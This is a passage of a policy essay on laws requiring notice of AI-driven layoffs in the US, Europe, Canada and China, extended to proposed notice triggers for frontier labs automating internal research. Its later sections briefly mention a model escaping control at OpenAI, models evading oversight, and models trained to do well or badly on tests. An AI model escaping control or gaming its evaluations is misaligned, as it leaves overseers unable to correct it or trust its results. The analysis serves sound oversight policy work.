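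The direction of the errors is clearer than their size. New York's zero is too low if the question is read literally. Challenger's figure is probably too high as a measure of jobs AI has already taken over, because it includes plans that run to 2030 and companies that benefit from mentioning AI. But it also misses companies that don't mention AI and jobs lost through attrition, so AI's full effect could be larger. New York's first year ended about when Block made its announcement. Filings from late 2026 and 2027 will be a better test because they come after far more companies began naming AI in public.

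### One layoff under three legal tests

Even an honest employer can struggle to answer the question. Suppose an insurer has 400 claims staff. Its sales fall by 10 percent, so it has 10 percent fewer claims to handle, and a new AI system cuts the work on each claim by 30 percent. The insurer now needs

400 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 252 people

and dismisses the other 148. How many of them lost their jobs to AI depends on which change the insurer counts first:

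- **Sales first.** The fall in sales removes 40 jobs and leaves 360. AI then removes 30 percent of those, which is 108.
- **AI first.** AI removes 120 jobs and leaves 280. The fall in sales then removes 28.

The two answers differ by 12 jobs, which either change alone would have eliminated. The company's records provide no basis for assigning those 12 to one cause. Splitting them equally attributes 114 job losses to AI, which is a reasonable convention, but a statute would have to adopt it.

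The June 2026 version of SB 951 covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI. The insurer could avoid reporting any layoffs by saying that falling sales contributed to its decision. A regulator might answer that the insurer would have kept 108 of the jobs despite the fall in sales, so AI was the sole cause of those layoffs. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group called sole causation "nearly impossible to establish", and the committee agreed.

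Under the enacted wording, "in whole or in substantial part", the insurer has to use the label, because AI accounts for between 73 and 81 percent of the cut, depending on the order it uses. It must then state how many of the layoffs are "substantially due" to AI. It could defend 108 or 120, or it could defend 148 by arguing that a single decision ended all the jobs and AI was a substantial part of the reason. The state's quarterly total could therefore vary by 40 jobs for the same layoffs.

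California courts use a "substantial factor" test in injury cases. The state's standard jury instructions describe a substantial factor as one that contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way, even if other causes also contributed. Applied to the layoffs, the test would cover all 148 jobs. The instructions allow an exception where the same harm would have happened anyway, so the insurer could try to subtract the 40 jobs that falling sales alone would have ended, which would bring the number back to 108.

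The difference between the last two tests shows when AI plays a smaller role. Suppose instead that sales fall by 25 percent and AI saves only 5 percent of the work per claim. The insurer then needs 285 people and dismisses 115. AI accounts for 15 or 20 of those dismissals, or about 13 or 17 percent.

| Test | Sales fall 10%, AI saves 30%: 148 dismissed | Sales fall 25%, AI saves 5%: 115 dismissed |
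|---|---|---|
| In whole | 0, or 108 if judged job by job | 0, since 15 jobs are too few for a notice |
| In substantial part | 108 to 148 | Probably 0 |
| Substantial factor | 148, or 108 with the exception | 115, or 15 with the exception |

A company that uses AI lightly during a slump could therefore report 115 AI layoffs under one test and none under another. In New York, the second layoff would not need a notice if the claims staff were the only people at the site, because 115 is less than a third of 400.

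David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes a related criticism of New York's reporting bill. He told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive rather than replacing them directly, apart from clear cases such as chatbots replacing support agents. The bill doesn't distinguish between the two, so he expects inconsistent data. The distinction matters less than he suggests, because more than 100 of the insurer's claims staff lose their jobs even though its AI only makes them faster. Kertai is right that the outcome depends on demand. If sales had grown by 43 percent instead, the insurer would have kept all 400.

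The insurer also has to give notice 60 days ahead, when the 30 percent saving from the system is still a forecast. If the real saving is 20 percent, the insurer needs 288 people and has to rehire 36, so its notice overstated the number of jobs lost to AI. Neither SB 951 nor New York's form provides for a correction.

Some layoffs are related to AI even though AI doesn't take over the work. According to the California committee, Oracle laid off 30,000 people in March 2026 to pay for AI infrastructure. SB 951 wouldn't treat that as an AI layoff, because it applies only where technology replaces or automates jobs. In its annual filing in June, however, Oracle reported that its workforce had fallen by about 21,000 and said that adopting AI had reduced its staff. A count based on stated reasons can easily mix layoffs that pay for AI with layoffs in which AI replaces workers.

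### Notices as an early signal of job losses

Layoff notices can be useful even when they don't show why jobs ended. Pawel Krolikowski and Kurt Lunsford, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, collected WARN notices going back to January 1990 for *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (2024). They found that when notices in a state cover more workers, new unemployment insurance claims and the unemployment rate then tend to rise, and private employment tends to fall. The link is strongest one and two months later, as one would expect from a law that requires 60 days' notice.

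They then combined the state figures into a national index called the WARN factor. In tests using only the data available at the time, adding the index to forecasting models made their predictions of changes in manufacturing employment substantially more accurate.

Notices are useful for forecasting layoffs even though they cover so few of them, because a forecaster needs only a sample that rises and falls with the total. If employers file notices for roughly the same small fraction of layoffs every year, a doubling of notices is a good sign that layoffs are rising.

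Employers don't yet label AI layoffs consistently enough for a count of them to show a trend. If California's labelled notices cover 500 jobs in one quarter and 1,000 in the next, AI may be replacing twice as many people, or more lawyers may have started advising their clients to use the label. The second explanation is a serious possibility in the first years of a new law, as the WARN Act's slow start suggests. New York's count is even less useful because it has stayed at zero, which gives no basis for prediction.

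The numbers may also be too small to show a trend. If AI had been the main cause of 1 percent of the job losses in New York's first year of notices, it would have accounted for about 280 workers. One insurer dismissing 148 claims staff would have changed that total by about half. A legislator would need several years of data, or data from several states using the same form, before a rise meant much.

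Researchers could avoid the problem of employers' motives by ignoring the stated reason for layoffs. Federal rules already require notices to state governments to list the affected job titles and the number of workers in each, unless the employer keeps those details available on request. A state could count the claims handlers, support agents and clerks in each month's notices and compare the totals with those for occupations AI can't yet do. A faster rise in the first group would be a warning that AI may be replacing workers. The comparison couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of offshoring, which affects many of the same jobs, and Krolikowski and Lunsford's success with manufacturing may not carry over to office work.

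California's notices will allow a better comparison because employers must list the tasks that AI will take over. A company that blames AI only because it is fashionable may struggle to write that list. Challenger and the labour data firm Lightcast similarly advised employers in October that a layoff plan citing AI should name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director. State officials could also check the labels against what companies tell investors. If a company credits AI in a shareholder letter and files a notice without the AI label the same week, those two documents would be enough for an official to ask why.

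## Notice joined to consultation in Europe, Canada and China

A WARN notice tells workers about a decision their employer has already made. Some unions and labour scholars think notice changes little unless workers also have a right to discuss the plan first. Canada's postwar labour laws rested on the idea that workplace change should be "negotiated rather than imposed", according to a report by a researcher named Baysal, summarised in Canadian HR Reporter's *Labour laws lagging behind AI disruption*. Early American plant closing bills also included a duty to consult, until the House removed it in 1985.

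Consultation could save jobs, because an employer that has to explain its plan early may find ways to cut fewer, such as retraining people or leaving vacancies unfilled. Representatives who can delay the plan may also win severance that individual workers could not. But an employer that has already made up its mind can treat the talks as a formality, and the delay then hurts everyone.

The European Union, Britain, Canada and China all require more discussion than the WARN Act does, but none of them lets workers veto a job cut.

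### The European directive

European countries have had common rules on mass dismissals since 1975. The current version is the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 98/59/EC* (1998), which each member state must write into its own law. A state can choose between two thresholds. One is 20 dismissals in 90 days, whatever the employer's size. The other applies over 30 days and depends on the size of the site. It is 10 dismissals at a site with 21 to 99 workers, 10 percent of workers at a site with 100 to 299, and 30 dismissals at a larger site. A company that replaced 90 of its 300 staff at once would reach either threshold, though it might not reach the WARN Act's.

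The employer then has to take these steps in order:

1. It starts consulting the workers' representatives "in good time", while it is still only contemplating the dismissals.
2. It gives them its reasons in writing, along with the number and type of workers affected, the timetable, the way it will choose them and the way it will calculate any extra payments.
3. It discusses how to avoid or reduce the dismissals and how to help those who lose their jobs, with the aim of reaching an agreement.
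4. It notifies a public authority, usually the employment service, and sends the representatives a copy so that they can comment.
5. It waits at least 30 days after that notification before any job ends. The authority uses the time to look for solutions, and a state may let it extend the wait to 60 days or longer.

Because the directive requires employers to give reasons for layoffs, a European employer that replaces its support staff with a chatbot has to explain this to the workers' representatives and the authority, even without a special AI law. A local subsidiary can't avoid this duty by saying that its foreign parent made the decision and withheld the information. The directive does not require anyone to publish the reasons, so it produces no count of AI layoffs like the one California is planning.

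Like the WARN Act, the directive does not cover attrition or public bodies. It leaves penalties to each country, but the Court of Justice of the European Union made it riskier to skip the notification in *Case C-134/24, Tomann* (2025). The court ruled that a dismissal cannot take effect until the 30 days have passed, and that an employer that dismisses people without notifying the authority cannot repair the mistake by notifying it afterwards.

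Germany's highest labour court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, applied this ruling in *6 AZR 157/22* (2026). An insolvent trading company with about 25 staff had dismissed a worker employed there since 1994, effective at the end of March 2021, without notifying the employment agency. The court held that the dismissal was void, but a second dismissal had already ended the job on 31 July 2021, so the worker gained four more months of employment. An American court could have awarded up to 60 days' back pay.

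Small errors in a notice don't have the same effect. Orrick's *Minor Errors in Mass Dismissal Notifications Do Not Automatically Invalidate Dismissals* (2026) describes a June ruling on a key manufacturer that announced 34 dismissals and made 31 or 32. The court upheld the dismissals because the difference did not stop the agency from preparing to help the workers. This matters for AI because an employer has to estimate how many people a new system will replace before fully adopting it.

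### Britain and Sweden

Britain kept its version of these rules when it left the EU. An employer planning 20 to 99 redundancies at one site within 90 days must start consulting at least 30 days before the first dismissal, and one planning 100 or more must start at least 45 days before.

In March 2022 the ferry company P&O ignored the duty, dismissing nearly 800 seafarers without consulting their unions and offering them severance. Its chief executive later told Parliament that the company had knowingly broken the law because no union would have accepted the plan. At the time, a tribunal could award each worker at most 90 days' pay. The Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled the maximum to 180 days from April 2026. For someone earning £600 a week, the new maximum is about £15,400, which is much harder to treat as an ordinary cost of restructuring.

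Sweden requires employers to notify the state earlier than most countries do. They must notify the public employment service at least two months before a small collective layoff and six months before one of more than 100 people. These periods are separate from the individual notice periods whose effects Cederlöf and colleagues measured. Swedish employers must also negotiate with their union before deciding on a major change to the business.

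### Germany's works councils

In Germany the workers' representatives are usually a works council, a body elected by the staff of a workplace and separate from any union. The Works Constitution Act gives the council powers when the employer plans a new system, when it plans a large change to the workplace, and when workers lose money because of that change.

The first stage comes well before any job cut. Since 2021 the Act has stated that employers must inform the council in due time about planned working procedures "including the use of artificial intelligence". The employer must consult the council early enough for its suggestions to influence the plan. A council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert, but since 2021 the law has treated the expert as necessary when the council must assess an AI system.

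The second stage covers what the Act calls alterations, which include closing or shrinking an important department and introducing entirely new work methods. The employer and the council negotiate a "reconciliation of interests", an agreement on whether, when and how the change will happen, as the law firm Buse's *Not without my lawyer* explains. If they fail to agree, either side can ask the Federal Employment Agency to mediate and then go to a conciliation committee. The committee cannot impose an agreement at this stage, and the employer may go ahead after genuinely trying to reach one.

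An employer that doesn't make the attempt owes money to the workers it dismisses. It can also be fined up to €10,000 for informing the council late or incorrectly, but the payments to workers are the larger risk.

The council has real power at the third stage, because the conciliation committee can impose a social plan if the two sides cannot agree on one. The plan compensates workers for their losses. The committee must consider the workers' chances of finding another job, so support staff whose whole occupation is shrinking have a case for higher payments. It must also make sure that the plan does not endanger the company or the remaining jobs. Someone who refuses a reasonable job elsewhere in the company gets nothing, which gives employers a reason to offer such jobs.

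German negotiators often start from severance of half a month's pay for each year of service. Under that formula, a support worker with ten years' service who earns €4,000 a month would receive €20,000.

If a change consists only of job cuts, the committee can impose a social plan only above certain thresholds. At a workplace with 250 to 500 people, the threshold is 15 percent of staff or 60 people. Workers who leave under agreements prompted by the employer count, so a company can't stay below the threshold by paying people to resign. If an AI system amounts to an entirely new work method, the change consists of more than job cuts. The thresholds may then not apply, and a council could argue for a social plan even when few people are leaving.

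Many workers have none of these rights. Magotsch and Schlote note in *Restructuring Business Operations* that the rules on alterations apply only where a works council already exists and the business has more than 20 employees eligible to vote. Companies less than four years old, including many of the start-ups most likely to build their business around AI, are exempt from imposed social plans.

### Canada's notice of new technology

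Canada has the closest precedent for an AI notice law. Sections 51 to 55 of the *Canada Labour Code* (1985), which date from the early 1970s, require a unionised employer to warn its union about a new technology even if it plans no dismissals.

The duty applies when an employer plans a technological change that is likely to affect the working conditions or job security of a "significant number" of the employees covered by a union contract. Under the Code, a technological change occurs when an employer brings in equipment or material of a different kind from what it used before and changes the way it works as a direct result. Regulations can set the number that counts as significant.

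The employer must give the union at least 120 days' written notice before it introduces the technology. The notice must describe the change, its date, the approximate number and type of employees affected, and the likely effect on them. If the union asks, the employer must also supply a detailed description of the change, the reasons for it and the names of the people it expects to be affected first. The 120 days is twice the WARN Act's notice period, and it is counted back from the day the system starts work instead of the day the jobs end. A company that installs a chatbot and then lets its support team shrink as people leave would not have to give notice under any American law, but a unionised Canadian employer might.

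Within 30 days of receiving the notice, the union can ask the Canada Industrial Relations Board, the federal labour tribunal, for permission to reopen bargaining on its contract. The Board can agree if the change is likely to substantially harm a significant number of employees. The two sides then negotiate over working conditions and job security, such as retraining, transfers or severance, but not over whether the employer may use the technology.

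Once the union applies, the employer may not introduce the technology. The freeze ends if the Board refuses permission. If the Board grants it, the freeze lasts until the two sides agree or complete the steps required before a strike or lockout, including conciliation. After those steps, the union can strike during its contract, which Canadian law otherwise forbids.

The Board can also act if the employer gives no notice. It can stop the change for up to 120 days, order the employer to take back anyone it displaced, and make it repay their lost wages. This is a stronger remedy than the WARN Act's back pay. The union has only 30 days to act from when it learned, or should have learned, of the violation.

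**How employers avoid the duty.** The Code offers three ways out:

- The employer gives notice of the technology before the contract is signed or, when an existing contract is up for renewal, by the last day for either side to open the talks. The union can then raise it in ordinary bargaining.
- The contract has its own procedure for negotiating the effects of new technology and settling any dispute.
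- The contract includes some help for affected workers and states that the Code's notice and bargaining rules don't apply.

The last of these lets a union trade the statutory rights for something else. That may be a good bargain, but a union that accepted a modest retraining clause before 2022 could not have known what it was giving up.

Employers send these notices to the union and don't have to send the government a copy, so researchers can't count them the way GAO counted WARN notices. Disputes become public mainly when a union goes to the Board. The exemptions are one likely reason for employers to send few notices. Another is that employers decide for themselves whether a job cut results from technology.

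In telecommunications, for example, Telus has cut 11,000 Canadian jobs and Bell about 8,000 since 2023, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Is Canadian labour ready for the AI invasion*, by Fred Wilson, a retired strategist for the union Unifor. Their union contracts include protections against layoffs caused by new technology. The companies attribute the cuts to efficiency and changes in customer service, but Wilson thinks the unions know technology is responsible. The same problem left New York's checkbox empty, though a Canadian employer has more to lose by admitting that technology caused the layoffs.

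Wilson also argues that the old definition fits AI badly. An employer could claim that an AI system performs a function the displaced workers never did, and that a model it reaches over the internet is not "equipment or material". A union could reply that a chatbot answering the same billing questions is a new way of doing the old work. The Board would have to decide, and both sides face some risk until it does.

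Wilson understates the rules by leaving out the reopened bargaining and the freeze. He describes them as merely obliging employers to give notice, predict the effects and explain their reasons. He is right about their reach, however. The Code covered about 1.06 million employees in late 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Building Canada Strong for All*, and only those with a union contract get the technology notice. Workers outside the Code fall under provincial law.

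Some provinces have similar rules for unionised workplaces. Manitoba requires 90 days' notice of technological change. British Columbia requires 60 days' notice of any change that affects a significant number of employees, and then requires the employer and the union to try to agree on an adjustment plan. Because the British Columbia rule applies whatever the cause of the change, it avoids any argument about whether AI was responsible.

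Federal employees without a union have a separate protection that also applies whatever the cause of the dismissals. An employer that dismisses 50 or more people within four weeks must give the federal labour minister 16 weeks' notice. The government asked about AI rules in its 2026 consultation on reforming the Code, which Wilson criticised for giving people only 30 days to respond.

### China's courts and its mass layoff rule

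In 2026 Chinese courts drew wide attention for rulings against employers that had replaced workers with AI. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) presents the rulings as a significant precedent. They are narrower than that headline because they concern individual dismissals, and Chinese law has a different rule for mass layoffs.

The best-known case involved a quality assurance supervisor named Zhou, who checked the output of AI models at a technology company in Hangzhou for 25,000 yuan a month. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the company gave the work to AI and offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan. When he refused, the company dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation. Zhou asked for more. An arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful,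 and two courts agreed.

The company had relied on Article 40 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007). It allows an employer to end a contract on 30 days' notice, or with a month's wages instead, after a "major change in the objective circumstances" that stops the contract from continuing. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that this means something like a relocation or a merger. It found that adopting AI was the company's own choice and that a 40 percent pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the company's reasons also did not include "business downsizing or operational difficulties".

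A Beijing case had the same result. The worker had collected map data by hand from July 2009 until the company automated the work in 2024 and abolished the department. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the arbitrators and two courts treated this as an ordinary business risk that the employer should have foreseen. They also found too little evidence that the company had first discussed a change of contract with the worker. *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Guangzhou court reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about a graphic designer.

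These rulings make it more expensive to replace a worker. Lawful severance in China is one month's wages for each year of service, and compensation for unlawful dismissal is twice that. The map data collector, with about 15 years' service, would be due roughly 30 months' pay instead of 15, unless the legal cap for high earners applied.

Article 41 of China's Labor Contract Law covers layoffs of at least 20 people or 10 percent of the workforce. An employer may cite technological innovation as grounds if the cuts are still necessary after it has tried changing workers' contracts. It must explain the situation to the union or all staff 30 days ahead, consider their opinions, and report its plan to the labour authorities. When choosing whom to keep, it must favour workers on long or open-ended contracts and those who are their family's only earner. If it starts hiring again within six months,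 it must offer the jobs to the dismissed workers first.

An employer in China may therefore find it easier to replace 120 people with AI than one. The consultation is weak, since the employer only has to consider the union's views, but the severance is generous. A worker with ten years' service would get ten months' pay, twice what the common German formula gives.

Chinese law could still change. The Hangzhou court called its judgment an "exemplary case" that could guide later ones, but *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that lawyers complain China has no unified AI law. The government said in May that it was working on comprehensive legislation. Wang describes a proposal by Ma Yide, a member of the national legislature, to make companies file an employment impact report before they use AI to replace workers on a large scale. The report would be closer to the Canadian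 technology notice than to a layoff notice, but it would go to a regulator instead of a union.

### One cut of 120 jobs in three countries

Suppose a telephone company has 300 staff in one support office. It plans to bring in an AI system on 31 December 2027 and dismiss 120 people that day. Its duties could be very different in Texas, Germany and Canada.

The Texas cut is large enough to trigger the federal WARN Act. Suppose the German office has a works council and the affected workers have ten years' service, which entitles them to four months' individual notice. The company must also notify the employment agency, because the cut exceeds 10 percent of the workforce, which the law firm CMS gives as the threshold. Suppose the Canadian workers have a union contract that doesn't exclude the technology rules.

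| 2027 | Texas | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, planning begins | Nothing | Company tells the works council about the planned AI and consults it | Nothing |
| May, cut of 120 proposed | Nothing | Talks begin on whether, when and how to make the cut, and on a social plan | Nothing |
| Mid-August | Nothing | Written details of the dismissals go to the works council | Nothing |
| 31 August | Nothing | Last day to notify the employment agency and then send dismissal letters | Nothing |
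| 2 September | Nothing | Notice period running | Last day to give the union notice of the AI system |
| 10 September | Nothing | Notice period running | Last day to notify the labour minister of the dismissals |
| 2 October | Nothing | Notice period running | Last day for the union to ask to reopen bargaining |
| 1 November | Last day to give workers or their union notice | Notice period running | System frozen if the union has applied |
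| 31 December | Jobs end | Jobs end, with social plan payments | Jobs end, unless the freeze continues |

The May date for the German talks allows about three months, and a difficult negotiation could take longer. The mid-August date is based on the requirement that the council get the details at least two weeks before the agency does, according to the FIM Portal, a German government information service.

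The German workers' representatives learn about the system almost a year before it starts, while the company can still change the system's design or its own staffing plan. That is close to a warning during testing, the timing that would cost employers least. The Canadian union learns about it four months ahead, and the Texas workers two months ahead.

At €20,000 per worker, the German social plan would cost €2.4 million. The Texas company would not have to pay severance. The Canadian cost is the hardest to predict because it depends on what the union wins and on whether the company avoided the procedure by announcing the system before its last contract talks.

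### Whether consultation saves jobs or slows AI

The delay gives the Canadian union much of its bargaining power. If the 120 workers earn C$1,200 a week and the AI system could replace them immediately, a 13-week freeze costs the company almost C$1.9 million in wages, or C$15,600 per worker. The company would save money by settling early for somewhat less. That would leave the workers better off, but their jobs would still end. Consultation is more likely to reduce the number of cuts where the company has other work that its support staff could learn, and the talks may help identify such work.

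*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews research on giving workers a formal role in running companies through works councils and seats on company boards. It finds zero or small positive effects on workers and firms, though the evidence does not rule out moderate gains in wages, productivity and job stability. These rights have neither noticeably damaged the companies studied nor saved large numbers of jobs.

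Evidence on technology is more mixed. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) used a 2016 survey and found that German workplaces with a works council had less digital technology than similar workplaces without one. The pattern was reversed where many people did physically demanding work, perhaps because the machines took over tasks that workers were glad to lose. Customer support is not physically demanding, so the first result is more relevant to chatbots. The comparison can't prove that the councils caused the difference, because staff may be more likely to elect one where they already distrust management's plans.

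German employers have complained about the cost of social plans. In a survey described by Eurofound, the EU's research agency for working conditions, one-quarter wanted to abolish the duty to agree on such plans. Their opposition does not show that the duty prevents investment.

All of this research predates the 2021 additions on AI, and none of it separates the effect of a right to be consulted from the effects of the severance and delay that come with it. Canada could provide a better test because its rule concerns the technology itself. Researchers would first need the notices, which the government could obtain by requiring employers to send it copies.

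## What event should trigger a lab's notice

A plant closing law applies when jobs end, but a lab can hand most of its research to AI without ending any. Suppose a lab has 4,000 research staff at one site in California. In January 2027 AI does 40 percent of its research tasks, and a year later it does 90 percent, while the lab still employs 4,000 people. The lab owes no notice under the WARN Act or California law, because nobody has lost a job.

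A lab's headcount can stay the same while AI's share of the work rises sharply. At the start, people do 60 of every 100 tasks. If they still do 60 a year later, but those are only 10 percent of the total, the lab now completes 600 tasks, and AI does 540 of them instead of 40. A lab that wanted only its old output could have managed with a sixth of its people, and would have had to announce more than 3,300 layoffs. A lab competing to build better models will usually prefer the extra research.

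The lab could dismiss 499 researchers without federal notice, as long as it didn't close a whole unit, though California's lower threshold would cover that cut. If Governor Hochul signs New York's annual reporting bill, a lab it covers would have to describe its use of AI even if its headcount didn't change. But the report for 2027 would not be due until March 2028, and it would go to the state's labour department.

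Outsiders can't easily check how close real labs are to this example. According to IFP, American law barely requires AI companies to disclose figures such as changes in the number of human research staff. METR saw Anthropic's staffing figures only because the company chose to share them. Company-wide totals would be a poor substitute, since a lab that grew from 4,000 to 5,000 people might have hired 1,200 salespeople and lost 200 researchers.

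### What labs must already report

Three states have passed safety laws for the most advanced models, according to ARI. California's and New York's both cover models that a company uses only internally. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 in an amended form that closely follows California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

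Such a company must publish a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Every three months, the company sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office in the Department of Financial Services in New York.

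Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The invented lab could assess these risks every quarter, find them low and file its summaries without reporting that AI's share of its research had more than doubled.

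Both laws also require a public report on each new model, but only when the company makes it available to others. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or other serious harm, so these reports come too late to be a warning.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the AI Act. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but that detailed reports on the model's abilities are due only when the company puts it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of its safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

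The newest commitments are voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In December they agreed to have minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Good controls of that kind might have caught the July escape at OpenAI, but they would not show how much of a lab's research AI was doing.

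### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared California's and New York's laws, the EU rules, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill. They found three weaknesses in how these rules treat internal deployment, and all three could apply to the invented lab.

It is unclear whether these laws would cover AI that a lab uses only internally. Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use, so the lab could argue that the AI systems doing its research were still an experiment. The Senate bill covers any developer of advanced AI, but its main penalty, a ban on releasing a model that doesn't comply, would not affect a model that the company never releases. The EU exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to develop commercial models should not qualify for this exemption, but its limits remain untested.

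Checks at fixed times could catch changes that build up gradually. A lab can keep training an internal model on its own code and giving it new tools, with no release date to prompt a review. The rules let the lab decide which changes are big enough to report. At the invented lab, AI's share of research rises by about one percentage point a week, and no single week's change looks important. Kwon and Casper describe the state summaries as quarterly, but New York lets a lab propose a different schedule for the state's approval, and California lets the lab set any reasonable schedule.

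Regulators may not know what to look for. Users, journalists and outside researchers notice problems in a public model, but few outsiders see an internal one. The Senate bill would let officials demand code and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York partly solves this by making large developers file a statement every two years that lists their names, offices, owners and contacts, but not their models.

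Drug companies submit trial plans to the US Food and Drug Administration before they test a drug on people. A lab's notice would also come in advance, but the law would first have to name the event that triggers it.

### Four possible triggers

A useful trigger fires while someone can still act on it, and an outsider can check whether it has fired.

**Layoffs or hiring stops in research jobs** are the easiest trigger to check, because employers already report their staff and wages to the state for unemployment insurance. They are also the least informative, and this trigger is never met at the invented lab. A lab can move researchers to other teams, use contractors or leave posts empty, and a hiring freeze may only mean that the lab is short of money.

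**AI's share of research tasks** is closest to what the public wants to know, but only the lab can measure it, and the result depends on how the lab counts. For example, an experiment might have four steps: choosing the question, writing the code, running the test and interpreting the result. If a person chooses the question and AI does the rest, the lab could report AI's share as 75 percent by counting steps, or as zero by counting only experiments that AI completes alone.

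A threshold on this share would at least trigger notice fairly early. If the hypothetical lab's share rises steadily, it passes 50 percent after about ten weeks and 75 percent after about eight months. But there is no evidence that the work becomes dangerous at any particular percentage.

**The share of computing power that AI-run experiments use** is easier to audit because data centres keep records of what runs on their machines. ARI would make this share the main figure in its quarterly reports and use labs' own estimates, such as the hours of human work that AI replaced, only as a supplement.

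A lab could still lower the share of its computing that goes to AI-run experiments without changing how it works. If those experiments use 30 of the lab's 100 units of computing, the share is 30 percent. If the lab then starts a training run that people designed and that uses another 100 units, the share falls to 15 percent, although AI is doing as much as before. A rule could prevent this by counting large training runs separately and requiring labs to report the total as well as the share. A lab might also have an employee click "approve" on each AI experiment and call it human-run. Kwon and Casper note that such mechanical thresholds are easier to verify but may not track the risk.

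**The end of human approval at set decision points** measures control directly. A law could name a few decisions that matter most:

- starting a large training run;
- changing the code that trains new models;
- changing the systems that monitor AI;
- allowing a new model to work inside the company.

A lab's approval records can show an auditor who signed off on each decision and when, but staff can sign off without really reviewing the work. If checking AI's work took a tenth of staff time at the start of the year, checking all of it at the end would take 135 percent, because there is 13.5 times as much. Staff would have to skip most of it or approve it unread. Someone who approves 200 plans in a seven-hour day spends about two minutes on each, and an auditor could see that in the records. ARI's test of meaningful oversight covers this problem because it includes whether people can still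 properly assess the volume of AI work.

| Trigger | Who can check it | How a lab could avoid it | When it fires at the invented lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research layoffs or hiring stops | State agencies, from payroll records | Transfers, contractors, unfilled posts | Never |
| AI's share of research tasks | The lab, with little outside evidence | Changing what counts as a task | After about eight months, if the threshold is 75% |
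| Computing used by AI-run experiments | Auditors, from computing records | Large human-run jobs, token approval | When AI runs enough experiments to pass the threshold |
| End of human approval | Auditors, from approval records | Approving without reading | When the lab plans the change |

Removing an approval step is the best trigger for advance notice because a lab decides to do it, much as an employer decides to close a plant, and so knows the date beforehand. AI's shares of tasks and computing rise gradually, and the lab finds out afterward that it has passed a threshold. Those figures belong in a regular report, where they can also reveal that a lab's approval steps have become a formality. If AI's share of computing triples while the number of human reviewers stays the same, an official has good reason to ask how carefully the reviewers are reading.

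Another option, which Kwon and Casper discuss, is a trigger based on what a model can do in tests, similar to the one in the AI Incident Reporting Act. Such a trigger could fire early, but a lab could train a model to do well or badly on particular tests. A model's ability to do research also doesn't show whether anyone has put it in charge.

A list of decision points would also have drawbacks. Kwon and Casper warn that rules covering too much internal work could burden ordinary research and discourage useful experiments. A small test that AI designs and runs overnight should not need a government filing. Limiting the duty to a short list of decisions at the few companies state law already covers would avoid most of that burden.

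### Who should receive it and what it should contain

State offices already receive the internal-use summaries, but they may lack staff who could judge a plan to let AI approve training runs. A federal office would be a more natural recipient. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would send similar summaries to the Department of Commerce, according to IFP. The department also houses the federal centre that tests AI models, which has apparently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

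That choice is risky because political appointees may not pass on an inconvenient warning if only they receive it. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House has had the centre's staff report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Sending the warning to a state office as well would let a second authority respond. New York's law already lets its office pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's equivalent provision covers incident and whistleblower reports but does not mention the summaries.

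The notice could borrow its form from SB 951, which makes employers list the tasks that AI will take over. A lab would state which decisions it was handing over, the start date, how often people had overruled the AI during testing, the results of its safety tests, and who could stop the system and return the decisions to people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that labs voluntarily give government agencies a document describing a model's abilities, tests and safety measures before using the model internally.

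California's code, as published on the legal database CounselStack, exempts the existing summaries from public records requests, and New York's law does the same. The safety case for secrecy is good when a report describes how a lab trains its models or where its security is weak. It is much weaker for a sentence stating that from 1 June 2027 AI will start training runs without human approval, because publishing it would not help rivals copy the system. The lab could publish that sentence and send the rest in confidence. States already publish WARN notices in roughly this form, giving the employer, the date and the number of jobs but little about the reasons.

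### Sixty days at the present pace

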